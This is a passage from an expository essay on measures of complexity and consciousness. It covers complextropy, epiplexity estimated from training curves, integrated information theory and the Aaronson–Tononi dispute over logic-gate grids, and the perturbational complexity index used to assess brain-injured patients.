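We also can't prove that any particular string is far above the limit, because Chaitin's theorem puts a ceiling on the sophistication we can prove, just as it does for K. Finzi and colleagues put that ceiling at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, which is lower than Shen's rough estimate of 100,000 bits. They contrast it with the terabytes of information in leading AI models. If the weights of such a model had a sophistication of a trillion bits, we could never prove it.

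### Limiting the computing time

The model in the proof is useless in practice because finding its members could take longer than the universe will last. An obvious fix is to allow only models that a computer can use in a reasonable time.

In 2011 Aaronson proposed a measure of this kind, called complextropy, to explain why a cup of coffee looks most interesting when the milk is half mixed in. For a string x of n bits, we consider programs that run in about n log n steps and print a random member of some set S containing x. The set counts as a model of x only if no fast program can distinguish x from a typical member. More exactly, any program that can draw samples from S and prints x within n log n steps must have at least log₂|S| − c bits, where c is a small constant. The complextropy of x is the length of the shortest sampling program whose set passes this test.

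Both time limits are necessary. If the sampling program had no limit, it could simulate the coffee cup from the beginning, and the score would never exceed log t plus a constant, where t is the number of steps since the milk went in. If the program that reconstructs x had no limit, Aaronson expects that the score would keep rising even after the coffee was fully mixed. A fast sampling program can only approximate the right set, and a reconstruction program with unlimited time could probably use the errors to describe x more briefly.

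He conjectured, without proof, that with both limits the score starts low, rises while the milk forms tendrils, and falls again once it has mixed. He chose the time limit n log n only as an example, and suggested that another limit, or a restriction to very simple circuits, might work as well. He decided against logical depth because a program that has a description of the tendrils' boundaries can fill in the rest of the cup almost at once, so the cup need never become deep.

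Aaronson and colleagues later used a cruder version of the same idea in their coffee experiment. They describe the size of the compressed, smoothed picture as an extremely time-limited form of sophistication, in which the only model allowed is the set of all cups that look the same after smoothing.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, as a time-limited measure for comparing sources of machine-learning training data, not for recognising minds. They explain that replacing K in the definition of sophistication with a version that allows only fast programs gives every string a trivial score. They therefore define epiplexity for a source of data, represented by a random variable X with a probability for each possible n-bit string.

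Each model is a program P that, within T steps, can both generate a string and calculate the probability of any given string. Let P* be the model that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the model. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode data from the source using the model. If two models tie, P* is the shorter one. The epiplexity of the source is the length of P*, written |P*|, and the source's time-bounded entropy is the second term for P*.

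This definition handles pseudorandom data well. Suppose a generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a billion bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The K of the output is only about 256 bits plus a constant, but a model without time to search through the seeds can do no better than to treat each bit as a coin toss. The total is at most about a billion bits, since the model "fair coin tosses" is always available. The second term is at least about a billion, because a model that encoded the output much more briefly would be a fast way to distinguish it from coin tosses. The first term, which is the epiplexity, is therefore close to a constant.

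An untrained network's weights therefore have almost the same low epiplexity whether they come from a generator or from coin tosses, although their Kolmogorov complexity can differ by billions of bits.

Simple rules can also produce data with high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues used one-dimensional cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends only on its value and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify the rule. They started rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the result. Rule 15 gives a repetitive pattern, which the models learned quickly. Rule 30 gives a pattern that looks random, and the models learned nothing. The models kept improving during training on rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher than for the other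 two.

### Reading structure from a training curve

The estimates come from a network's loss during training, which measures how many bits the network needs to encode each new piece of data before learning from it. The simpler method adds up how far the loss was above its final value at each step. If the loss averages a tenth of a bit per token (a word or part of one) above its final value over a billion tokens, the estimate is 100 million bits. The sum is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls immediately. It is large when the loss falls slowly over a long time.

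Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length runs within the time limit. They also use a stricter method, which trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network, then counts the bits needed to specify that data to someone who already has the student. This method gives an explicit program with a known running time, but takes two to ten times as long. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times higher, though the two methods mostly rank sources in a similar order.

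With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, measured epiplexity was highest in web text, lower in records of chess games and lowest in small images, where more than 99% of the information was random. In all three, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

Finzi and colleagues can prove much less about high scores. They assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. They then show that some sources of n-bit data have an epiplexity of at least a fixed multiple of log n, but they don't identify any of these sources. For n = 10¹⁵, this guarantees only some unspecified multiple of 50 bits, about the same order as the limit for effective complexity with unlimited time. They call this a very modest amount of structure, much less than natural data appears to contain.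 The evidence for scores in the millions or billions therefore comes from training networks, and nobody knows how much a better search for short models would change those figures.

### Whose computer sets the score

When time is limited, an object's score depends on the computing budget. For data generated by Rule 54, the best network available on a small budget learns shortcuts, such as which shapes occur and what happens when two of them collide. As the budget grows, the network learns more shortcuts and the estimated epiplexity rises. Once the budget is large enough to run a different kind of network, which can apply the rule one step at a time, shortcuts are no longer needed and the epiplexity suddenly drops. If we used epiplexity as a test for minds, the same data could be below the cutoff on a small computer, above it on a larger one, and below it again on an even larger one.

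Similarly, a short program can in principle play perfect chess by searching every line to the end, but the search would take far too long. A player with a realistic amount of computing time needs something like AlphaZero's network, with its millions of learned weights.

Finzi and colleagues think that such drops are unusual and that, at realistic budgets, more computing reveals more structure in natural data. They allow that a vastly larger budget might let a short program model the world from the laws of physics, but expect that no real observer could do that much computing. A defender of the cutoff could therefore fix the budget at a level real observers can reach. For the brain record, Aaronson's n log n comes to about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps, which the fastest supercomputers can do in a fraction of a second. But n² would come to 10³⁰ steps, and nothing about minds seems to favour either budget.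 We also can't set the budget by the brain's own history, because a budget large enough to simulate that history would again allow a short sampling program, and the complextropy would drop.

For a fixed amount of data, the estimated epiplexity levels off as computing increases, but the level depends on how much data there is. In the formula that Finzi and colleagues derive from standard scaling laws, the level grows as the amount of data to the power 1 − β, where β describes how quickly the loss falls with more training data. If β were 0.3, twice as much data would raise the score by about 60%, so two years of recordings of a person's behaviour would score higher than one year.

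The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. With a large enough budget, the position-first format had higher epiplexity, apparently because the network had to work out how the position could have arisen. Networks trained on it were also better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at solving chess puzzles. The players and their moves were identical, so the difference in score can't reflect anything about the minds that produced the games.

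Koppel originally asked how much intelligence we must attribute to the source of a string. High sophistication would at least be evidence of something elaborate in the string's past if time were unlimited, but it isn't when time is limited, because the model can then be much longer than the program that produced the data. In a detective story, for example, the author can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, while a reader has to work out the name from the evidence. Rule 54 has no author, only eight bits and a random starting row, yet a network with a modest budget has to learn far more than eight bits to predict it.

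## Integrated information, how far a system's parts constrain one another

Integrated information is the central quantity of integrated information theory, or IIT, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. The theory is meant to explain which physical systems are conscious, how conscious they are and what their experience is like. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, in *Integrated information theory* (2026), trace the theory to a late-1990s proposal by Tononi and Gerald Edelman, who argued that every experience is a single whole and also one of a vast number of possible experiences, and that the brain activity behind it should have both features too.

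The theory concerns conscious subjects and does not address intelligence. A system can score high even if it is useless at every task. Conversely, in *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) hold that a digital computer that behaved just like a person would experience next to nothing.

### From experience to causes

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version of the theory. It starts with experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start with the brain and look for whatever accompanies experience. Albantakis and colleagues argue that the existence of experience is beyond doubt, because doubting it is also an experience. They then list five properties that they think every conceivable experience must have.

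Their example is waking up in a white room and seeing the wall, the bed and your own body. The experience exists for you, whether or not anyone else is watching (they call this intrinsicality). It is this particular experience and no other (information). You don't see the left side of the room separately from the right (integration). The experience has definite borders, taking in the wall in front of you but not the one behind your head (exclusion). It also has a structure, in which your body is on the bed and the bed is in the room (composition). The list leaves out space, time and a sense of self because we can conceive of experiences without them, and some people apparently have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs.

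Each property becomes a requirement on the physical system. Albantakis and colleagues hold that to exist physically is to have causes and effects. A conscious system must therefore affect itself in a specific way and as a whole, and it must have definite borders and parts with effects of their own. They claim that meeting all these requirements is necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

Albantakis and colleagues call the step from the list to the requirements an "inference to a good explanation", so it is not a proof. Barrett and colleagues think the list is mostly sound, but they point out that exclusion isn't obvious, because we can't tell by introspection whether some slightly smaller or larger experience is going on in the same brain.

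### Two bits by hand

The idea behind the number is easiest to see in a simplified version of Tononi's early measure, which Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, set out in 2014. Take a system of variables that a fixed rule updates all at once, and divide the variables into two groups, A and B. Hold B at its present values, set A at random, and work out the entropy of B's next values, in bits. Call this EI(A→B), the effective information from A to B. Then do the same in the other direction and add the two:

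Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The Φ of the whole system is this sum for the weakest division. To find the weakest division, we divide each sum by the number of variables in the smaller group and choose the division with the smallest result. Without that correction, the weakest division would usually be one variable against all the rest, because one variable can't carry much information.

Suppose the system is two bits, A and B, and at every step each takes the other's value. There is only one way to divide them. If we set A at random, B's next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is one bit of entropy. The same holds from B to A, so Φ is two bits.

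Now suppose each bit keeps its own value. Setting A at random has no effect on B, whose next value is certain, so the entropy is zero. The same is true in the other direction, so Φ is zero. Both systems can hold the same four states, so you can't tell them apart from a snapshot, and they differ only in how their bits act on each other.

### The present measure

The current measure starts from a table that lists, for each state the system could be put into, the probability of every possible next state. Every starting state gets equal weight, however rarely the system visits it, because Albantakis and colleagues want the result to depend only on the system's own causal powers.

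Let s be the present state and t a possible next state. The present state has this much effect on t:

p(t|s) × log₂ [ p(t|s) / p(t) ]

Here p(t|s) is the chance that s leads to t, and p(t) is the average chance of t over all starting states. The logarithm measures how far s raises the chance of t above that average. Multiplying by p(t|s) lowers the score when s leaves the outcome uncertain. The next state with the highest score is the effect the system specifies.

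Next we cut the system into parts, replace the signals that cross the cut with random noise, and measure the loss:

φₑ = p(t|s) × log₂ [ p(t|s) / p_cut(t|s) ]

We make a matching calculation backwards from the present state to its likely cause and keep the smaller of the two results. A cut may block signals in one direction or both and divide the system into any number of parts. The weakest cut has the smallest loss per connection it could sever. The system's integrated information, written φₛ, is the total loss at that cut.

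For the two bits that copy each other, p(t|s) is 1. Cutting both connections makes each bit's value random, so p_cut is 1/4 and the loss is log₂ 4, or two bits. Cutting a single connection loses one bit. Both cuts lose one bit per connection, and the rule for ties is to take the larger total, so φₛ is 2, as before. Two bits that keep their own values again score 0 as a pair, but each now scores 1 on its own because it determines its own next state, so the theory implies two minimal consciousnesses side by side.

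In *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (October 2025), Mayner, Marshall and Tononi proposed a revision that overturns these results. They argue that a system can make a difference to itself only if more than one outcome is possible. A perfect copying device in state 1 can only stay in state 1. They therefore add a second quantity, −log₂ p(t|s), which is zero when the outcome is certain, and limit φₛ to the smaller of the two. Perfect copiers now score zero. A single unit that usually keeps its value but sometimes flips scores highest, at 0.427, when it keeps its value 74.4% of the time. By the same formulas, two bits that copy each other score at most about 0.75, when each copies correctly about 77% of the time. At least one later paper, *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026), uses the revised definition.

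The units and time steps must also be chosen. In a brain, the units could be molecules, neurons or whole regions, and the time steps could be milliseconds or minutes. The rule is to use whichever choice gives the highest φₛ. Mayner and colleagues work through an example with two noisy AND gates. If the noise is high enough, treating the gates as one larger unit gives a higher φₛ than treating them as two.

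Small phi determines whether a system is conscious and where its borders are, and capital Φ measures how much consciousness it has. To calculate Φ, we work out what each subset of the system's units causes and what causes it, then find where these causes and effects overlap. Each subset and each overlap has its own small phi, and Φ is the sum of these values. The pattern that the causes, effects and overlaps form is supposed to be the experience itself, and to explain details such as why a melody seems to flow.

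### A maximum instead of a minimum

Many overlapping sets of units can have a positive φₛ. A human brain has one, and so presumably do half of that brain and the brain together with the optic nerves. By the exclusion requirement, among overlapping sets only the one with the highest φₛ is conscious. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three units, a, B and C. The pair aB has a φₛ of 0.17, all three together have 0.13, and a alone has 0.06, so the pair is conscious and the other two sets are not.

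The theory sets no minimum φₛ for consciousness, except that it must be above zero. An isolated system with a φₛ of 0.06 would be conscious, while the trio, at 0.13, is not, because it contains a better-integrated system. Whether a system is conscious also depends on its surroundings, since connecting it to a larger system with a higher φₛ would end its separate consciousness even if nothing inside it changed.

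Tononi and Koch accept that consciousness is graded, that it is common among living things and that some very simple systems have a little. They deny that everything is conscious, because a heap of sand or a group of people doesn't form one integrated whole. Barrett and colleagues argue that if exactly one system is conscious wherever candidate systems overlap, then every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at any moment. Something in each grain of sand would then be conscious, even though the heap isn't. Nearly all of these systems would have almost no content, and Tononi's group calls them "ontological dust".

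Barrett and colleagues offer an alternative for anyone who doesn't want to call the dust conscious. We could call it "proto-conscious" and reserve "conscious" for systems whose structure passes a certain level of complexity. That restores a threshold, but they don't say where it lies.

In integrated information theory, a random string and the digits of pi have no Φ until something physical carries them, and the score then belongs to the paper or memory chip that holds them. A fossil presumably has almost no Φ as a whole, since its parts hardly affect one another. A crystal is less clear, because its atoms do push and pull on their neighbours. A lookup table's score depends on how it is built. The theory's most disputed case is the grid of logic gates.

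### Aaronson's trivial circuits

Aaronson thinks the hard problem of consciousness, why there is any experience at all, is too much to ask of a scientific theory. He credits IIT with tackling a more modest one that he calls the Pretty-Hard Problem, which is to say which physical systems are conscious. Since we can't measure consciousness directly, he argues, we can only test a proposed answer against cases where common sense already has a firm view. His argument against the theory has three premises:

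1. A system is conscious if and only if its Φ is large, and the larger its Φ, the more conscious it is.
2. Some circuits that do only trivial arithmetic have a larger Φ than any brain.
3. Those circuits are not more conscious than people.

They can't all be true, and he gives up the link between Φ and consciousness.

Evaluating a polynomial provides the construction needed for the claim about circuits. The inputs are n numbers, used as the polynomial's coefficients, as 3, 5 and 2 are in 3 + 5x + 2x². The outputs are its values at n points. We keep only remainders after division by a large prime p, so each number takes log₂ p bits. Whichever inputs we randomize and whichever outputs we observe, as much information passes between them as their sizes allow. For any division into A and B, the information flow in each direction is therefore the size of the smaller group times log₂ p bits.

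Dividing by the size of the smaller group then gives 2 log₂ p every time. Every division ties for weakest, and the early definition didn't settle ties, so Φ could be anything from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p. Aaronson got around this with what he calls an "ironic little hack". He made the circuit worse, by calculating only half of the values and printing each one twice. The weakest division is now the even split that keeps duplicates together, and

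Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

which is half of all the information the system can hold. He found it disturbing that he had to reduce the mixing to get a high score. Albantakis and colleagues have since added a rule for such ties.

If n is 10¹⁴, which Aaronson thinks existing computers could manage, Φ is above 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than twice Turing's highest estimate of a brain's storage capacity. Yet the circuit only evaluates polynomials, the same operation used in the error-correcting codes that let DVD players read scratched discs.

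Aaronson argues that sparse wiring can mix information almost as well as connecting everything to everything. This matters because a physical gate has only a few wires, and Φ might collapse if we calculate it for the gates. In a network that mathematicians call an expander, every group of gates on one side connects to a noticeably larger group on the other, even if each gate has only three wires. He is confident that an expander of XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, could have an enormous Φ, though he didn't work out an example in full. His circuit runs in one direction and stops, but we can remove this limitation by feeding the output back in as the next input.

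He concludes that a high Φ is not sufficient for consciousness. He leaves open that it might be necessary, and that looking for well-integrated regions might be a decent way to find the parts of the brain that matter for consciousness.

### Tononi's conscious grid

Tononi answered within days in a 14-page reply titled "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)". Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi accepted the example and simplified it, arguing that even a flat square grid of XOR gates, each connected to its neighbours, is conscious if it is large enough.

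A square grid of n gates has √n gates along each side, so a cut down the middle severs about √n connections, and the grid's Φ is about √n. Cutting a single connection splits a row of gates in two, so the row's Φ stays tiny however long it is. A grid of 10¹⁴ gates would have a Φ of around ten million. It would need about 5 × 10³⁰ gates to match Aaronson's polynomial circuit, but Φ rises without limit as the grid grows.

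Tononi points out that even when we look at a blank wall, we are aware of countless locations at once, and of which are near each other and which lie above or to the left. He argues that something physical must specify these relations, and that a grid does so through its connections, whether its elements are on or off. In his group's later, more precise account, any connected patch of units in a grid contributes to Φ, because any cut that divides it severs a connection, while a set of separated units contributes nothing as a set. The patches overlap in the same pattern as the spots we can pick out in our visual field. Barrett and colleagues count this as an achievement, since no other major theory of consciousness explains why space feels extended.

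Integrated information theory may well explain what a grid-like region contributes to a brain's experience, but the match between patterns can't settle whether a grid alone would have any experience. A city map also matches the city's layout, and this shows only that the map represents the city.

Aaronson asks why a rope should be different from a wall. On a rope he also sees points to the left and right of each other, in a natural order that a wall lacks, yet a row of gates gets almost no Φ. Supporters of the theory have since linked a chain of neurons connected in one direction to the feeling of time passing.

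Under the 2025 revision, a grid of perfectly reliable gates has only one possible next state, so its φₛ is zero and it isn't conscious. Making the gates slightly unreliable raises φₛ above zero. If the most likely next state has probability p, φₛ can't exceed −log₂ p, and for n two-state units it can't exceed n × p either. These limits keep φₛ below about log₂ n. Combining them gives a ceiling of about 41 for 10¹⁴ gates and about 31 for a brain of 86 billion neurons, if we treat each neuron as a single switch. The ceiling therefore rises very slowly with size. It applies to φₛ, which determines whether the grid is conscious. The amount of consciousness, Φ, is a sum over patches of the grid, and a larger grid has vastly more of them.

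### How far intuition may decide

Tononi's general defence is that science often overturns common sense, as Copernicus did, so a theory of consciousness should be judged by the facts. Aaronson replies that we first need to know what the word means. If a thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, we would reject the thermometer, since boiling water is part of what we mean by "hot". Similarly, people are clearly conscious and walls clearly are not. A definition that gets these cases right can still surprise us about fish, foetuses and AI systems.

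The philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of the theory, commented on Aaronson's posts. Chalmers distinguished two tasks that the Pretty-Hard Problem combines, building a theory that matches our intuitions about which systems are conscious and building one that is right about which systems are conscious. The grid shows that IIT fails at the first task, but it is evidence against IIT on the second only to the extent that our intuition about grids is reliable.

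That intuition is weaker than the one about boiling water. Anyone can touch both the kettle and the ice, but each of us has felt only our own consciousness. We judge other systems by how closely they resemble us, and a grid might be conscious without having any of the features we normally look for. The same doubt applies to the theory, because its five properties also come from human experience. A property that seems essential to every experience might be essential only to the experiences people can imagine.

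Tononi also cites evidence from the brain. The cerebellum has around 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex, but lacks sideways connections between its basic modules. It should therefore have low integration, and removing it hardly affects consciousness. Aaronson objects that if we can't assume a grid is unconscious, Tononi can't assume the cerebellum is either, since it might have a rich experience of its own that it can't report.

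This objection doesn't undermine all of Tononi's evidence. A patient without a cerebellum can still tell us what she sees, so the cerebellum isn't needed for the consciousness she reports, and the theory correctly excludes it. This is a success in predicting the borders of human consciousness, but it doesn't support the theory's claims about systems that can't report anything.

A month later, Aaronson published two letters from Virgil Griffith in *Integrated Information Theory*. Griffith had just finished a doctorate under Koch after more than six years of work on the theory. He agreed that Φ could at most be necessary for consciousness, and wrote that Tononi might have to "wash his hands of sufficiency claims" to win over other scientists. He also agreed that nobody had derived the formula for Φ from the theory's starting points, which he called "a pothole in the theory". Later versions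 partly answer this. Albantakis and colleagues say that their formula for the effect of one state on another is the only one with three properties they require. But the 2025 revision changed the formula, and with it the result for every deterministic system.

Griffith defended the theory's treatment of the grid by comparing consciousness to heat. People once found it hard to believe that the coldest thing they had ever touched contained a lot of heat, and the idea that everything is a little conscious might be similar. Aaronson answered that this idea had never bothered him. He objects to how the theory ranks things by consciousness, which is as though Kelvin's scale had made an ice cube hotter than the Sun and a popsicle colder than it.

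It is also unclear what having more consciousness would mean. In Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, a critic argues that a grid with ten times our Φ surely doesn't have ten times as many experiences, or hear sounds ten times as loud. Barrett and colleagues argue that a high Φ shouldn't count as "more consciousness" at all. They would describe a system's consciousness by at least three numbers: its average Φ over time, how much the contents vary, and how complex their structure is. A large grid of inactive gates scores high on the first, but the contents of its experience never change and consist only of empty space. Its experience would therefore be minimal, whatever its size.

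This weakens the grid objection considerably but answers only part of Aaronson's case, because his circuits can run repeatedly and enter a new state at every step, so their contents would vary. This reply also leaves the theory without a single scale. Barrett and colleagues concede that nobody has specified which aspect of experience Φ captures, and that the theory has no obvious place for a sense of self or the capacity to suffer.

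### A number nobody can calculate for a brain

Barrett and Mediano (2019) raised a more technical objection to the previous version of the theory in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, and Barrett and colleagues apply it to the current one. The formulas require the probability of each next state given the present state alone, which is available only if the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Describing neurons simply as firing or silent doesn't meet this condition, because what a neuron does next also depends on when it last fired.

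For a system with memory, the instruction to set some units at random is ambiguous, because it fixes their present states but not their past ones, which also matter. Barrett and Mediano considered giving every possible past equal weight, but the result doesn't always converge as the past grows longer, for example in a random walk. Since the theory requires us to compare all possible descriptions of a system, a single description with memory is enough to leave the result undefined. Brains have memory under the descriptions that neuroscientists normally use, so strictly speaking the theory's measure is undefined for them.

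Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. A neuron's voltage varies continuously with no sharp limits, and equal probability can't be spread over an unlimited range. Barrett and colleagues add that fundamental physics describes the world with continuous fields, while the theory requires separate units that change in steps.

A defender could say that the smallest physical units have no memory, and that we should build every larger description from them. Mayner and colleagues use a framework of this sort for their two AND gates and get definite answers. Nobody has applied it to anything realistic. According to Barrett and colleagues, people have calculated Φ only for toy models with a handful of on-off units.

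We can't calculate Φ for larger systems because the number of possible cuts grows too fast. There are 524,287 ways to divide 20 units in two and about 52 trillion ways to divide them into any number of parts, not counting the choice of which direction of each connection to block. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which we can divide in two in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways. We must then repeat the calculation for every subset of neurons that might have the highest Φ. Aaronson conjectured that even a rough estimate of Φ is infeasible in general, although he doesn't count this against the theory. By contrast, we can at least find an upper limit on K for a large file in seconds by compressing it.

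Researchers therefore use substitutes for Φ, including a clinical index based on the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Barrett and colleagues insist that these are proxies, not approximations. Newton's theory approximates Einstein's for a rocket because we can work out how large the error might be, but no formula connects the substitutes to Φ, just as none connects a country's economic output to its standard of living. On simple test systems, the substitutes often change in opposite directions when the same setting changes.

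### The 2025 test

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of IIT against its main rival, global neuronal workspace theory. On the rival theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of both theories agree in advance on what would count against them. The plan appeared in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). Tononi, Koch, Chalmers and Stanislas Dehaene, a leading advocate of the rival theory, all signed the final report, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

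The 256 participants looked at images that stayed on a screen for varying lengths of time. The researchers recorded their brain activity with blood-flow scans, magnetic-field sensors, and electrodes inside the skull. According to IIT, regions at the back of the cortex should keep working together for as long as the person sees the image. According to workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex should become active briefly when the image appears and again when it vanishes.

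Neither prediction was fully confirmed. Activity at the back of the cortex lasted as long as the image, as IIT's supporters expected, but the regions there did not stay synchronised. The prefrontal cortex responded to the start of the image but mostly not to its end. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review of such measurements, reports that the same prefrontal sites responded strongly to the start, and argues that weak instruments therefore can't explain the missing response to the end. The consortium declined to name a winner.

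The lack of synchrony is a setback for IIT's account of the brain, because its supporters had chosen synchrony as evidence that the parts were acting as a whole. But it provides little evidence about IIT's general rule for consciousness, because the experiment didn't measure φₛ or Φ, and its predictions depended on extra assumptions about where in the brain the maximum lies and how it would show up in recordings. Finding synchrony would not have made the grid more plausible. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

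### Whether the theory is scientific

By then the theory's standing was already in dispute. In September 2023 more than 100 academics signed an open letter that called it pseudoscience. In the passage that Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* reproduces, they complained that the theory might imply that even plants are conscious. They wrote that the pseudoscience label should apply until someone can test the theory as a whole, not just "some hand-picked auxiliary components" that it shares with other theories. They also said that the theory had some intellectual merit.

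In March 2025 some of them published a fuller argument, *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025). It drops the emphasis on the "pseudoscience" label and argues that integrated information theory is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact", as Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times. *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) examines the charge and looks for lessons the field could take from the dispute.

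As critics point out, no experiment can reveal whether a grid of gates has experiences, since it can't report them and nobody has an independent test. But that is true of every theory that extends beyond creatures able to communicate, including the theory that grids are unconscious. Scientists often accept claims about things they can't observe, such as the interior of a black hole, because the theory behind them has passed demanding tests elsewhere. IIT doesn't yet have that kind of support. Barrett and colleagues point out that the best evidence for it, from sleeping, anaesthetised and brain-injured people, fits equally well with a weaker version, in which integration goes along with consciousness in human brains and nothing follows about grids.

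## The perturbational complexity index, a measured cutoff in patients

Doctors sometimes have to judge whether a patient with a severe brain injury is conscious when the patient can't speak or move on request. Researchers built the perturbational complexity index (PCI), one of the substitutes for Φ, to help them. PCI normally falls between 0 and 1. Unlike K, depth, sophistication and Φ, it has a cutoff, 0.31, that researchers set by measuring people.

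Casali and colleagues, including Tononi, introduced the index in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (2013). Like integrated information theory, their reasoning starts from the unity and variety of experience. If brain activity is also unified and varied, a disturbance in one part of a conscious brain should spread to other parts, which should respond in different ways.

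### From a magnetic pulse to a number

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse through the skull and makes neurons in one patch of cortex fire. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity for the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse about 150 to 250 times and average the recordings. The person doesn't have to see, hear, understand or do anything.

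A computer model then estimates, from the voltages on the scalp, which currents flowed at many points across the cortex. A statistical test picks out the points that responded significantly at each instant. The result is a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each point and a column for each instant. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a relative of the methods behind zip files, counts how many different patterns it needs to describe the table. The index is

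PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H(p))

where c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the table and p is the share of entries that are ones. H is the function that gave the length of the biased coin's record.

Suppose a table has a million entries and a tenth of them are ones. H(0.1) is about 0.469 and log₂ L is about 20, so a random table with the same proportion of ones would need about 23,500 patterns. If the brain's response needs half as many, its index is 0.5.

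Dividing by H(p) makes the index depend less on how much of the brain responded and more on how varied the response was. Casali and colleagues tested one volunteer awake and in deep sleep. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse set off a chain of responses in many regions at different times, and the index was 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused a short, local response, and the index was 0.21. A much stronger pulse during sleep activated large parts of the cortex, but they all stayed active together for a few hundred milliseconds. Because this response was repetitive, the index was only 0.23.

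### What happens to noise

The formula on its own would give coin tosses the highest score, as K does. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* puts a completely integrated system at 0 on this scale, a completely random or disconnected system at 1, and normal waking consciousness in between.

Most noise is removed before the compression. Activity unrelated to the pulse comes at different moments after each repetition, so it mostly cancels in the average, and the statistical test discards most of what is left. Only a response that reliably follows the pulse produces ones in the table. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review by an international group of experts, describes the index as the compressibility of the deterministic part of the response. A blended brain would have no reliable response to compress.

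If the pulse evokes almost no response, nearly every entry is zero, H(p) is close to zero, and dividing by it gives an unreliable number. Casali and colleagues warn that a pulse aimed at damaged cortex may give a misleading result for a patient whose brain works well elsewhere.

Many researchers prefer to disturb the brain with a pulse, even though recording it undisturbed would be simpler. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) explains that similar patterns of activity can occur with and without consciousness, and that a pulse reveals how activity spreads from one region to another, which is hard to see in an undisturbed recording.

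### Setting the cutoff on people who could answer

Casali and colleagues analysed 208 sessions from 52 people, 32 healthy and 20 with brain injuries. People in a vegetative state open their eyes but show only reflexes. Those in a minimally conscious state show some behaviour beyond reflexes, such as following an object with their eyes, but can't communicate. People with locked-in syndrome are aware but almost completely paralysed, and the two in the study communicated by moving their eyes up and down.

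| State | People | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Anaesthesia with propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Anaesthesia with xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
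| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

The highest value in any healthy person who had lost consciousness was 0.31, and the lowest in anyone healthy and fully awake was 0.44. Any cutoff between these values would have separated the two groups perfectly. The choice matters for patients, because a cutoff of 0.40 would have classified many of the measurements from minimally conscious patients, which averaged 0.39, as unconscious.

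Casarotto and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set the cutoff more formally. They measured 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, including healthy volunteers and people with brain injuries who could communicate. Some were awake, some were unconscious, and some were conscious but disconnected from their surroundings, as in a dream. For each possible cutoff, the researchers counted how many conscious people it would correctly identify and how many unconscious people it would wrongly include. The best cutoff separated the two groups without error. Lutkenhoff (2020) gives it as a score above 0.31, using the highest value from any stimulation site, and reports that it was based on 540 measurements.

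The cutoff classified all 150 people correctly, which is impressive, but Casarotto and colleagues had chosen it to fit those same people. Even without that problem, zero errors in 150 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%.

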